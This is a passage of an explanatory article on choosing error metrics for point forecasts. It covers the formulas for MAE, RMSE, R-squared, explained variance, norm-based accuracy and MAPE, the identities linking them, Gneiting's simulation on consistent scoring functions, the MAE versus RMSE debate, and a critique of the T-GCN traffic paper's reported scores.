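# Choosing error metrics for point forecasts: what mean absolute error, explained variance and accuracy each hide

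## The scores, their formulas and how they are related

A point forecast is a single number issued for an uncertain future quantity, such as next week's sales of a product. The forecaster usually knows more than one number can convey. A predictive distribution gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and the forecaster issues one feature of it, such as its mean or median, as the point forecast. Once the outcomes are known, an analyst compares them with the forecasts and summarizes the errors in a score.

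Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, sorted more than 40 scores into a typology, but the same three ranked highest in the four surveys he collected from 1982 to 2007. In the 1982 survey, the mean squared error or its root led with 34 percent, against 15 percent for the mean absolute percentage error. By 1995 the percentage error led with 52 percent, against 10 percent for the squared error or its root, and it stayed ahead in both surveys of the 2000s. The surveys asked different people in different ways, so only the direction of the change is informative. *Operational Research* (2023), a broad review of the field, still describes the percentage error as very popular in practice.

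Research papers often report four or five scores side by side. When one model leads on all of them, this often amounts to fewer than four or five separate pieces of evidence, because some of the scores are the same number on a different scale.

### Errors in the units of the quantity

The observations are $y_i$, the forecasts are $f_i$, and there are $n$ of each. The error is $e_i = f_i - y_i$, so a forecast that is too high has a positive error. The textbook chapter *Error measures* uses this sign convention because it matches everyday intuition, and notes that statisticians and machine learning researchers commonly subtract the other way round. Of the scores below, only bias depends on which convention is used.

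$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2}$$

Bias is the average error with its sign. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average size of the errors regardless of sign. RMSE, the root mean square error, is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared errors. Bias, MAE and RMSE have the same units as the quantity being forecast, such as dollars, kilometres per hour or watts per square metre. MSE has those units squared, so the MSE of a cost forecast is in "squared dollars", as Botchkarev points out.

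Forecasts with zero bias can still be poor, because errors of +2 and −2 average to zero. Errors can cancel across places as well as over time. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a paper on forecasting pharmaceutical sales, reports bias separately for each series because errors of opposite sign in two regions can cancel in the portfolio average.

RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does. RMSE squared equals MAE squared plus the variance of the absolute errors, so RMSE is never below MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size. RMSE reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{n}$ times MAE when one of the $n$ forecasts accounts for all the error.

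*Error measures* gives an example in which changing one observation reverses the ranking of two forecasts by MSE but not by MAE. Demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. The first forecast is always 11, so it is wrong by 1 every month, alternately too high and too low. The second follows the alternation but is always 0.5 too low. The second forecast is better on both MAE (0.5 against 1) and MSE (0.25 against 1), though it is biased and the first is not. If one observed 10 is changed to 20, the second forecast still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8) but now has the higher MSE (11.25 against 9).

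### Scores without units

An MAE of 15 is excellent if sales average 2,000 and poor if they average 30. The remaining four scores account for this by dividing the error by a quantity in the same units. They differ in which quantity they use, and this causes most of the confusion.

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

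$$\text{norm-based accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\lVert y - f\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert} \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_i \frac{|e_i|}{|y_i|}$$

R-squared is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for a constant forecast equal to the average of the observations, and negative for forecasts worse than that constant. It is a skill score, the fraction by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple reference forecast, in this case the average. That average comes from the test period itself, so nobody knew it when the forecasts were made. R-squared also depends on how much the observations vary. An RMSE of 50 gives an R-squared of 0.96 when the observations have a standard deviation of 245, and 0.75 when they have one of 100. The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, therefore cautions that values from different datasets may not be comparable.

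The explained variance score uses the R-squared formula but replaces the mean squared error with the variance of the errors. Variance ignores the average error, so adding 1,000 to every forecast doesn't change the score. The two scores are easy to mix up because they are equal in the most familiar setting, a least-squares regression with an intercept, where the errors average exactly zero on the data used to fit it. On new data, the average error may not be zero, so the scores can differ. The scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score* notes that the score does not account for systematic offsets and advises that R-squared is usually preferable.

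Norm-based accuracy is common in papers on traffic. *T-GCN* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a neural network for forecasting speeds on a road network, calculates it from a matrix of observed speeds and a matrix of forecasts. It divides the Frobenius norm of their difference (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) by the Frobenius norm of the observations, then subtracts the ratio from one.

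MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, divides each error by its own observation before averaging, so swapping forecast and outcome changes the result. A forecast of 10 for a demand of 8 is 25 percent off, while a forecast of 8 for a demand of 10 is 20 percent off. When an observation is zero, the term is undefined. Some software skips such cases, but *Error measures* objects that this amounts to ignoring the forecast whenever demand is zero. scikit-learn instead replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, so any miss there produces an enormous percentage. Another option is to divide the total absolute error by the total of the observations. This ratio, the weighted MAPE, equals MAE divided by the mean observation, so it ranks models on the same data exactly as MAE does.

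### Three things called accuracy

"Accuracy" in a results table has at least three meanings, so readers need to check the formula. In traffic studies and many solar power studies, it is the norm-based score. Elsewhere it is 100 percent minus MAPE. Banerjee, Koti and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids*, so their reported accuracy of up to 91 percent for electricity demand corresponds to a MAPE of about 9 percent. In wind and solar power, it is often one minus the error divided by capacity, where capacity may mean everything installed at the plant or only the part that is running. *Supporting renewable energy planning and operation with data-driven high-resolution ensemble weather forecast* (2025) uses the running part in its wind power score, under the name "startup capacity". Xu (2025) also uses the running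 capacity in *An improved wind power prediction via a novel wind ramp identification algorithm*.

In classification, accuracy means the share of predictions that were right. None of these three scores measures that, and all three can be high for a forecast with no skill. For example, if demand alternates between 10 and 12, a flat forecast of 11 has an R-squared of exactly zero because it always predicts the average. Yet its norm-based accuracy is 0.909, and 100 percent minus its MAPE is 90.8 percent.

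### Two identities

The first identity ties explained variance to R-squared. For any set of numbers, the mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Applied to the errors, this gives

$$\text{MSE} = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \text{bias}^2 .$$

Divide both sides by the variance of the observations. The left side becomes one minus R-squared, and the first term on the right becomes one minus the explained variance score. Rearranged:

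$$\text{explained variance} = R^2 + \frac{\text{bias}^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} .$$

The worked example in the scikit-learn guide confirms this. The observations are 3, −0.5, 2 and 7, and the forecasts are 2.5, 0, 2 and 8. The library returns 0.948 for R-squared and 0.957 for explained variance. The bias is 0.25 and the variance of the observations is 7.297, so the extra term is 0.25² / 7.297 = 0.0086, which is the gap between the two unrounded scores.

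Explained variance is never lower than R-squared, because the difference between them is a square. If a table shows a lower value for explained variance, it contains an error or the two columns come from different calculations. The square root of the difference, multiplied by the standard deviation of the observations, gives the size of the bias but not its direction. Readers can therefore calculate the size of the bias even when a paper doesn't report it, which makes explained variance more useful alongside R-squared than alone.

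The second identity concerns norm-based accuracy. The norm of the errors is the square root of their sum of squares, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times RMSE. The norm of the observations is likewise $\sqrt{n}$ times their root mean square. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ cancels:

$$\text{norm-based accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{root mean square of } y} .$$

The denominator contains only observations. So does the denominator of R-squared, which is one minus RMSE squared over the variance of $y$. When several models face the same test data these denominators are constants, and a model with a lower RMSE necessarily has a higher R-squared and a higher norm-based accuracy. The three scores must rank the models identically. If a model leads on all three, it has led once. Among the scores of accuracy defined above, only MAE, MAPE and explained variance can put the models in a different order. (Accuracy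 relative to a fixed capacity, when RMSE is the error in it, belongs with the three.)

Dividing a model's RMSE by one minus its norm-based accuracy gives the root mean square of the observations. The result must be the same, up to rounding, for every model in a published table, which gives readers a simple way to check the table.

The two unitless scores can still leave very different impressions. Eliminating RMSE between them gives

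$$1 - R^2 = (1 - \text{accuracy})^2 \left(1 + \frac{\bar{y}^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}\right),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the observations. The higher the quantity sits above zero relative to its own variation, the more flattering norm-based accuracy becomes. It even depends on where the scale begins: the same temperature forecasts come out far more accurate in kelvin than in degrees Celsius, while R-squared does not move.

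### One pooled test set

The argument about ranking requires every score to come from one pooled set of forecasts and observations. Many studies cover dozens of roads, stations or products. Their analysts can either pool all the errors and compute each score once, or compute a score for each series and average the results. *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (2026), a paper on forecasting sunlight minutes ahead, explicitly pools all samples and forecast steps before taking any ratio. *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence* (2026) instead averages the MAE of 18 series for its solar power forecasts, so that each series counts equally however many valid observations it has.

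Pooling the stations' data and averaging their R-squared values are both defensible, but the average R-squared can rank models differently from the pooled RMSE. Suppose two stations have equally many observations, with variances of 100 and 10,000. Model A has mean squared errors of 50 at the first station and 1,000 at the second, and model B has 10 and 1,200. Model A has the lower pooled RMSE, 22.9 against 24.6. But its R-squared values are 0.50 and 0.90, which average 0.70, while model B's are 0.90 and 0.88, which average 0.89. Model B does much better at the low-variance station, which contributes little to the pooled error.

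Averaged and pooled scores can be mixed unintentionally. When the data are in a table with one column per station, scikit-learn's R-squared function by default scores each column and averages the results, while the norm-based formula pools all the entries. For one of their baselines, the classical time-series model ARIMA, Zhao and colleagues calculated the error at each node of the road network and then averaged, so the identities need not hold for its reported scores.

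### Five hours of sunlight

Suppose a station measures solar irradiance of 0, 100, 400, 700 and 300 watts per square metre (W/m²) in five successive hours. Forecast P is 50 too high every hour (50, 150, 450, 750, 350). Forecast Q is right except in the fourth hour, when it gives 540 instead of 700. The observations have a mean of 300, a variance of 60,000 and a root mean square of 387.3.

| Score | Forecast P | Forecast Q |
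|---|---|---|
| Bias (W/m²) | +50 | −32 |
| MAE (W/m²) | 50 | 32 |
| RMSE (W/m²) | 50 | 71.6 |
| R-squared | 0.958 | 0.915 |
| Explained variance | 1.00 | 0.932 |
| Norm-based accuracy | 0.871 | 0.815 |
| MAPE | undefined | undefined |

Q has a much lower MAE, but P does better on RMSE, R-squared and norm-based accuracy. By the second identity, those three results are equivalent. P's errors are all the same size, so its RMSE equals its MAE. Q's error is all in one hour, so its RMSE is $\sqrt{5}$ times its MAE of 32, which is the upper limit.

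P's explained variance is 1.00, although all five of its forecasts are wrong. The first identity accounts for the difference from R-squared: 50² / 60,000 is 0.042, and 0.958 plus 0.042 is 1. For Q the extra term is 32² / 60,000, or 0.017. Subtracting 50 from each of P's forecasts would make them all exact, but an analyst who saw only the explained variance would have no reason to suspect that P needed correcting. Q's error is harder to correct because the other four hours contain no sign of it.

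MAPE can't be computed for the first hour because the observed value is zero. Without that hour, MAPE is 21.6 percent for P and 5.7 percent for Q. If the software replaces the zero with a tiny number, MAPE is 4.6 percent for Q and extremely large for P. The three definitions of accuracy also give different results. For a plant whose output is proportional to sunlight and reaches capacity at 1,000 W/m², P is 78 percent accurate by MAPE without the dark hour, 87 percent by the norm-based formula, and 95 percent relative to capacity. The corresponding figures for Q are 94, 82 and 93 percent.

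### Why sunlight is hard to score

This example uses irradiance, the solar power arriving per unit area, measured on a horizontal surface. It is zero at night and has an upper limit by day that changes with the height of the sun. *Suppressing the non-Gaussian statistics of Renewable Power from Wind and Solar* (2015) distinguishes two versions of that limit. The irradiance above the atmosphere depends only on astronomy, while the irradiance under a cloudless sky also depends on the composition and haziness of the air. Dividing the observed irradiance by the cloudless-sky value gives the clear-sky index. The distribution below the limit is skewed. In mostly clear periods, values are most likely to fall just below the limit, with a long tail of lower values from hours when a cloud passes. Under thick cloud, they cluster near the bottom of the range.

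Night-time zeros affect the scores even when every model forecasts them correctly. Adding five night hours to the example, with both forecasts correctly at zero, halves P's MAE to 25, lowers its RMSE to 35.4 and raises its R-squared from 0.958 to 0.976, although no daylight forecast has improved. *Efficient Deep Learning for Short-Term Solar Irradiance Time Series Forecasting* (2025), which compares models for Ho Chi Minh City, warns that night-time zeros deflate error rates and inflate accuracy scores, and scores day and night separately. The warning does not apply to norm-based accuracy, which stays at 0.871 because correctly forecast zeros add nothing to either norm. For night hours alone, the R-squared formula divides by zero because the observations have no variance, and scikit-learn by default returns a perfect 1.0 if the forecasts are also zero. Scoring each hour of the day separately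 and then averaging would include these perfect scores for the night hours.

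## A simulation in which the best-informed forecaster loses

The sunlight forecasts P and Q each led on some of the scores, so a reasonable reader could prefer either. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) presents a less ambiguous case, a simulation in which one forecaster clearly knows more than her two rivals but loses to one or the other of them on three of four common scores.

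The forecasters predict the daily value of an imaginary, highly volatile asset. Each day's value $Y_t$ is the square of a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The variance changes from day to day:

$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.20\,Y_{t-1} + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.05 .$$

A high value therefore makes the next day more volatile, and the effect fades over the following days. The mean of the squared draw is $\sigma_t^2$, which averages 1 in the long run.

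The statistician knows this formula and the current variance, so she forecasts $\sigma_t^2$, the true mean given everything up to the day before. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 daily forecasts from each. He then added a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who knows everything the statistician knows and also which score will apply, and tailors his forecast to that score.

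| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Lower is better in every column. The last two columns are ratios, so 1.00 means 100 percent. The relative error divides by the forecast, unlike the percentage error.

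Among the first three forecasters, the statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist narrowly beats her on absolute error and beats her by a factor of 18 on percentage error. The optimist has by far the largest absolute error but a lower relative error than the statistician.

The pessimist's narrow win on absolute error depends on the number he chose. A forecast close to zero misses by almost the asset's whole value, which averages about 1, so a pessimist who said 0.01 would have lost to the statistician. Mr. Bayes's error of 0.86 is stronger evidence of a problem. He has the same information about the asset as the statistician, but his absolute error is 11 percent lower only because he issues a different number.

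Gneiting's table has no R-squared column, but its squared errors are enough to calculate R-squared. The mean squared error of a constant forecast depends only on the constant and the mean and variance of the observations. The optimist's and the pessimist's scores therefore give two equations, whose solution is a mean of 0.998 and a variance of 6.71. R-squared is then 0.24 for the statistician, −0.13 for the pessimist and −2.39 for the optimist. The statistician's 0.24 looks poor, although nobody could forecast the mean better than she does. The explained variance score is exactly zero for both the optimist and the pessimist, because it ignores bias and a constant forecast explains none of the variation in the observations.

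The squared errors also depend heavily on this particular run. The model's equations imply long-run values of about 11.1 for the statistician, 31.7 for the optimist and 16.6 for the pessimist. The ranking is the same, but the statistician's figure is more than double the one in the table. A few extreme days dominate the average, and even 100,000 days can contain too few of them to bring it close to the long-run value.

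### Why each score has a different winner

Let $f$ be the forecast and $Y$ the uncertain outcome. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-Y)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \big(f-\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2 .$$

The forecaster cannot change the first part, and the second is zero only when $f$ is the mean. The mean therefore minimises expected squared error, whatever the shape of the distribution.

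For absolute error, suppose the forecaster raises $f$ by a small amount $\delta$. The error grows by $\delta$ for outcomes below $f$ and shrinks by $\delta$ for outcomes above it, so the expected absolute error changes by

$$\delta\,\big[P(Y<f)-P(Y>f)\big].$$

Raising the forecast helps as long as more than half the probability lies above it. The improvement stops at the median.

In the simulation, the median is far below the mean. Half of all draws from a normal distribution with mean zero fall within 0.674 standard deviations of zero, so the median of the squared draw is 0.674², or 0.455, times $\sigma_t^2$. When absolute error is the score, Mr. Bayes forecasts this median, which is less than half of the statistician's forecast of $\sigma_t^2$. Her forecast is too high on 68 percent of days because rare, very high values raise the mean.

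Percentage error is absolute error divided by the outcome $y$, so the same miss counts for more when the outcome is small. The argument for the median still works if each outcome's probability is first multiplied by $1/y$. The best forecast under MAPE is therefore the median of this reweighted distribution, which gives more weight to small values. Suppose sales will be 50, 100 or 150 with equal probability. This distribution is symmetric, with a mean and median of 100, but a forecast of 100 has an expected percentage error of 44.4 percent, while a forecast of 50, the lowest possible outcome, has one of 38.9 percent.

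In Gneiting's simulation, values very close to zero are so common that the reweighted distribution doesn't exist, and the best policy under MAPE is to forecast the smallest value possible. Mr. Bayes forecasts 0.0000000001 every day and has an error of 100 percent. In a table that defines accuracy as 100 percent minus MAPE, his accuracy would be zero and the statistician's about minus 26 million percent. The optimist's percentage error is about 100 times the pessimist's because the optimist's forecast of 5 is 100 times the pessimist's forecast of 0.05.

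Relative error instead favors higher forecasts, because it divides by the forecast. It equals $y$ times the absolute difference between $1/f$ and $1/y$, so large outcomes get more weight. The best forecast is the median of the outcome distribution after weighting each probability by $y$. In the simulation, this is 2.366 times the mean, about five times Mr. Bayes's forecast for absolute error.

The asset is an extreme case. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) gives an example of a mildly skewed distribution with a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120. Forecasting the median instead of the mean lowers the expected absolute error only from 0.195 to 0.192 and raises the expected squared error only from 0.060 to 0.062.

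In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 outcomes of a skewed weather quantity. The forecasts they compared all used the same information and included the mean, the median and the 90 percent quantile, which the outcome has a 90 percent chance of staying below. The mean had the lowest RMSE (7.58, against 7.75 for the median) and the median had the lowest MAE (5.00, against 5.09 for the mean), so using the wrong one of the two raised the error by about 2 percent. The quantile forecast had an RMSE of 12.46 and an MAE of 9.79, but was by far the best under a score designed for that quantile. Similarly, three different forecasts of solar irradiance for a single hour can each be best under a different score.

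### Consistent scores

These results can be turned around. Instead of asking which forecast is best for a given score, an analyst can ask which scores are suitable for a given feature of the predictive distribution. Let $t$ be that feature, such as the mean. A score $S$ is consistent for it if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(t,Y)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[S(f,Y)\big]$$

for every forecast $f$ and every distribution under consideration. In other words, a forecaster who reports the requested feature can't expect to do better by reporting anything else. The score is strictly consistent if every other report does worse. Gneiting credits the term to the meteorologists Murphy and Daan, who used it in 1985 and stressed that a score is consistent only for a particular feature, never in general.

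Squared error is consistent for the mean, but so are many other scores. Under mild conditions they are exactly the Bregman functions,

$$S(f,y) = \phi(y)-\phi(f)-\phi'(f)\,(y-f),$$

where $\phi$ is any convex function, meaning one whose curve never dips below its tangents. Choosing $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives squared error. To see why the whole family works, take the expected score of a forecast $f$ and subtract the expected score of the true mean $m$. The difference is $\phi(m)-\phi(f)-\phi'(f)(m-f)$, the height of the curve at $m$ above its tangent at $f$. That height is never negative, so no forecast does better than the mean.

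For the quantile at level $\alpha$, the consistent scores are, again under mild conditions, those of the form

$$S(f,y) = \big(\mathbf{1}\{f\ge y\}-\alpha\big)\big(g(f)-g(y)\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{f \ge y\}$ is 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is any function that never decreases. With $g(y)=y$ and $\alpha=0.9$, each unit of forecasting too low costs nine times as much as a unit too high. With $\alpha=0.5$ the two cost the same, and the score is half the absolute error. Taking $g$ as the logarithm gives the absolute error of the logarithms, which is also consistent for the median.

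MAPE is also consistent, but for the reweighted median, which few users would knowingly ask for. Gneiting notes that MAPE favors severe underforecasting and advises businesses to reconsider using it.

Gneiting calls a feature elicitable if it has a strictly consistent score, and some features have none. Osband showed that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable feature, any mixture of them must have that value too. The variance fails this test. An outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 10 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of them has a variance of 25. Gneiting proved that conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases and a popular measure in finance, is not elicitable either. Because it has no strictly consistent score, he saw no clear way to compare forecasts of it.

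### Naming the score or the feature in advance

The three original forecasters were not told which score would be used to judge them. Gneiting argues that asking for "some" point forecast and then applying "some" score is "not a meaningful endeavor". He proposes that the organiser either announce the score in advance, so that every forecaster can tailor the forecast to it as Mr. Bayes does, or request a particular feature, such as the mean, and use only scores that are consistent for it.

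Either remedy would change how many studies report results. Gneiting counted 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that summarised forecasting performance with an average score. Squared error appeared in 21 of them, absolute error in 10, percentage error in 8 and other scores in 4. These add up to 43, so some papers used several. Gneiting accepts several scores if all are consistent for the same feature, and if they are not, he would let each competitor submit a separate forecast for each. (The retail forecaster Stephan Kolassa has raised a similar objection to judging one sales forecast by several scores.)

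*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023), a guide for Swiss actuaries, turns this into a procedure. It advises choosing the feature according to the business goal, checking that it is elicitable, and only then picking a strictly consistent score. The main example predicts the cost of 82,017 workers' compensation claims. These costs are strongly skewed, with a large gap between mean and median, and the guide chooses the mean because an insurer needs it to set prices. The expected cost of a portfolio is also the sum of the expected costs of its claims. Medians generally don't add up this way, so an insurer that charged the median for skewed claims would usually collect too little.

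Announcing the score in advance can create a different unfairness. Developers of AI weather models can train them to minimise the score that a benchmark will use, often squared error. Models that simulate atmospheric physics have no such training step. Gneiting and colleagues therefore convert each model's output into probability forecasts by the same statistical method, and score those instead. The method uses only the order of a model's forecasts, so in their simulation the mean, median and quantile forecasts all received the same score, 3.52. On real weather data, the AI model GraphCast still beat the leading physics-based model. However, the score measures only potential performance. Like explained variance, it is unaffected by a constant bias, and it is also unaffected by any other distortion that keeps the forecasts in the same order. Gneiting and colleagues still prefer to name the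 score in advance where doing so treats competitors equally.

### The dispute over MAE and RMSE

Geoscientists have argued about MAE and RMSE mostly without reference to means and medians. In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, Willmott and Matsuura (2005) called MAE the "more natural" measure of average error and RMSE an inappropriate one. They objected that RMSE combines the average size of the errors with how much those sizes vary and the square root of the number of errors. In their example, sets of four errors all have an MAE of 2, but the RMSE ranges from 2 (when every error is 2) to 4 (when one error is 8 and the rest are zero).

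The third item on their list, the number of errors, is weaker than the other two because it only sets an upper limit on RMSE. MAE and the variance of the absolute errors together determine RMSE's actual value.

Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, replied that the four-error example shows only that the two measures differ, since one could equally hold RMSE fixed and let MAE vary. They also rejected Willmott and colleagues' claim that measures based on squares violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. RMSE satisfies this rule, although the mean squared error does not.

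Chai and Draxler argued mainly that RMSE suits errors with a normal distribution. They generated artificial errors with a standard deviation of 1, and in samples of 100 or more, RMSE came within 5 percent of the true value. But MAE settled just as steadily at 0.80, the value a normal distribution implies. If errors are known to be normal and unbiased, multiplying MAE by 1.25 gives the standard deviation, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer RMSE. Chai and Draxler did not claim that RMSE is superior overall, and they recommended reporting a combination of measures.

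Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) went further than the 2005 paper in their *Eos* article *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, arguing that RMSE "erratically" overestimates average error and that comparing models by RMSE "lacks merit". As evidence they estimated monthly rainfall at South American weather stations from neighbouring stations. RMSE exceeded MAE by very different amounts from place to place, with larger gaps at some of the wetter stations near the equator. This variation shows that one measure can't replace the other, but it is evidence of overestimation only if RMSE is supposed to estimate MAE.

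Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, traced the question back more than two centuries and called the choice a false dichotomy. His answer starts from likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data actually observed. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\text{constant} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-f_i)^2 ,$$

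so the model with the lowest RMSE is the most likely one. If they instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the sum of squares gives way to a sum of absolute errors, and the model with the lowest MAE is the most likely.

Hodson faulted both sides for not giving the theoretical justification for their measures. He argued that Chai and Draxler had wrongly tied MAE to uniformly distributed errors. He agreed with Willmott and his co-authors that MAE is less sensitive to outliers, but said better alternatives exist. He also did not favour reporting both measures by default, because he considers the second unnecessary and potentially confusing when the evidence clearly supports one error distribution.

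Mean squared error has a practical advantage over MAE because it splits neatly into parts such as bias and variance. The most recent contribution from the MAE side, Robeson and Willmott's *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components* (2023), uses weights to divide MAE into three parts: bias, a tendency to exaggerate or understate the highs and lows, and remaining scatter. For a reconstruction of the Upper Colorado River's annual flow, MAE was 2.12 billion cubic metres, of which 34 percent came from the second part, mainly because the model underestimated high flows. The weights can make bias look smaller than it is. In the paper's six-value example, the predictions average 1 too low, but the bias part of MAE is only 0.67. Robeson and Willmott recommend reporting the ordinary bias as well.

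### What consistency settles and what it leaves open

MAE describes the size of the errors more simply than RMSE does, but the simulation shows why it can be a poor basis for ranking forecasters. The statistician's average miss was 0.97 and the pessimist's was 0.96, yet the pessimist's forecasts would have badly misled anyone who needed the mean. For skewed quantities, choosing between MAE and RMSE means choosing between the median and the mean, and that choice should depend on what the user needs the forecast for.

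Hodson's argument is instead about how much data a reliable comparison needs, which depends on the shape of the errors. Squared error is consistent for the mean even when the errors are far from normal, as in the simulation, so using it doesn't require normal errors. The shape of the errors matters most when the predictive distribution is symmetric, because the mean and median are then equal, MAE and RMSE are both consistent for that value, and the analyst can choose between them on noise alone. The less noisy metric is RMSE when the errors are normal and often MAE when they have heavy tails.

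Even after the user has chosen the mean, infinitely many scores are consistent for it, and they can rank forecasters differently. Suppose the outcomes on two days are 1 and 100. Forecaster A predicts 2 and 100, and forecaster B predicts 1 and 104. A has the lower mean squared error, 0.5 against 8. But the score $y/f-\log(y/f)-1$, known as QLIKE, is also a Bregman function, and it depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. B has the lower mean QLIKE, 0.0004 against 0.097.

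*Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) lists the conditions under which such disagreements can occur: the models are wrong in some way, the sample is finite, or each forecaster has information that the other lacks. Most real comparisons meet at least one of them. If the forecasts are ideal and one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more, that forecaster has the lower expected score under every consistent scoring function.

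*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) offers a way to check whether the choice of score matters. In its example, an investor can pay a cost $\theta$ for an uncertain revenue $y$, and does so if the forecast is above $\theta$. If forecast and revenue fall on the same side of $\theta$, the decision was right and the loss is zero. Otherwise the loss is the distance between $y$ and $\theta$. Every score that is consistent for the mean is a weighted combination of these losses over all possible values of $\theta$. Squared error gives every value of $\theta$ the same weight, while QLIKE gives much more weight to low ones.

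An analyst can therefore plot each forecaster's average loss against $\theta$, which gives a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is lower throughout, that forecaster wins under every score consistent for the mean. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the weights, and the user has to decide which values of $\theta$ matter for their decisions.

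## A traffic study and the five-score table it passed on

Gneiting objected to judging one point forecast by several scores that favor different features of the predictive distribution. In a well-documented case from traffic forecasting, Zhao and colleagues judged every model in their 2018 T-GCN preprint by RMSE, MAE, norm-based accuracy, R-squared and explained variance. Later papers reused the five scores and often copied the preprint's numbers and mistakes as well.

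T-GCN joins two neural networks. A graph convolutional network (GCN) combines each road's speed with the speeds on connected roads, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) models how speeds change over time. Zhao and colleagues tested it on taxi speeds from 156 roads in Shenzhen, recorded every 15 minutes in January 2015, and on speeds from 207 highway sensors in Los Angeles, recorded every 5 minutes during one week of March 2012. They kept a fifth of each data set for testing, which in Los Angeles is about 34 hours. They compared T-GCN with models that included GCN alone, GRU alone, and a historical average that forecasts from past speeds. The comparison with GRU matters most, because GRU is T-GCN without the information about which roads connect.

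### Best on every score but one

The preprint says that T-GCN performs best "under all evaluation metrics for all prediction horizons". Its own table contradicts this.

| City and horizon | GRU, MAE | T-GCN, MAE | GRU, RMSE | T-GCN, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, 15 min | 2.6814 | 2.7061 | 4.0483 | 3.9162 |
| Shenzhen, 30 min | 2.7009 | 2.7452 | 4.0769 | 3.9617 |
| Shenzhen, 45 min | 2.7207 | 2.7666 | 4.1002 | 3.9950 |
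| Shenzhen, 60 min | 2.7431 | 2.7889 | 4.1241 | 4.0141 |
| Los Angeles, 15 min | 3.0602 | 3.1802 | 5.2182 | 5.1264 |
| Los Angeles, 30 min | 3.6505 | 3.7466 | 6.2802 | 6.0598 |
| Los Angeles, 45 min | 4.0915 | 4.1158 | 7.0343 | 6.7065 |
| Los Angeles, 60 min | 4.5186 | 4.6021 | 7.6621 | 7.2677 |

GRU has the lower MAE and T-GCN the lower RMSE in all eight comparisons. At 45 and 60 minutes in Los Angeles, the historical average has a lower MAE than either, at 4.0145.

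T-GCN leads on the other four scores at every horizon in both cities, winning 32 of the 40 comparisons. But RMSE, norm-based accuracy and R-squared always rank models in the same order on a given test set, so 24 of those wins are eight wins counted three times. Explained variance could rank models differently if their biases differed, but for GRU and T-GCN it almost always matches R-squared to within 0.001. The 40 comparisons therefore support only two findings, that T-GCN is better on squared error and GRU on absolute error.

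Together, the two scores also imply that the sizes of the errors at 15 minutes in Shenzhen have a standard deviation of 3.03 for GRU and 2.83 for T-GCN. GRU's errors are smaller on average but vary more in size. Zhao and colleagues say that graph convolution smooths the forecasts and that T-GCN does poorly at the peaks. A smoother forecast may also avoid some of GRU's largest errors.

There is a reasonable case for trusting RMSE here, because T-GCN is trained to minimise the norm of its errors. For the usual norm, this means minimising squared error, so the model aims at the mean speed. The road map lowers RMSE by 1.8 to 5.1 percent, but it raises MAE, the better score for a user who wants the median, by 0.6 to 3.9 percent. Whether the road map helps therefore depends on the score. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes the benefit of spatial structure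 as real but "sometimes overstated", and recommends that researchers separate it from the benefit of modelling time well.

### Checking the table by division

Dividing RMSE by one minus norm-based accuracy should give the same root mean square speed for every model. The results for 15-minute forecasts are below, next to those from *A3T-GCN* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group that adds an attention mechanism to weight past moments by importance.

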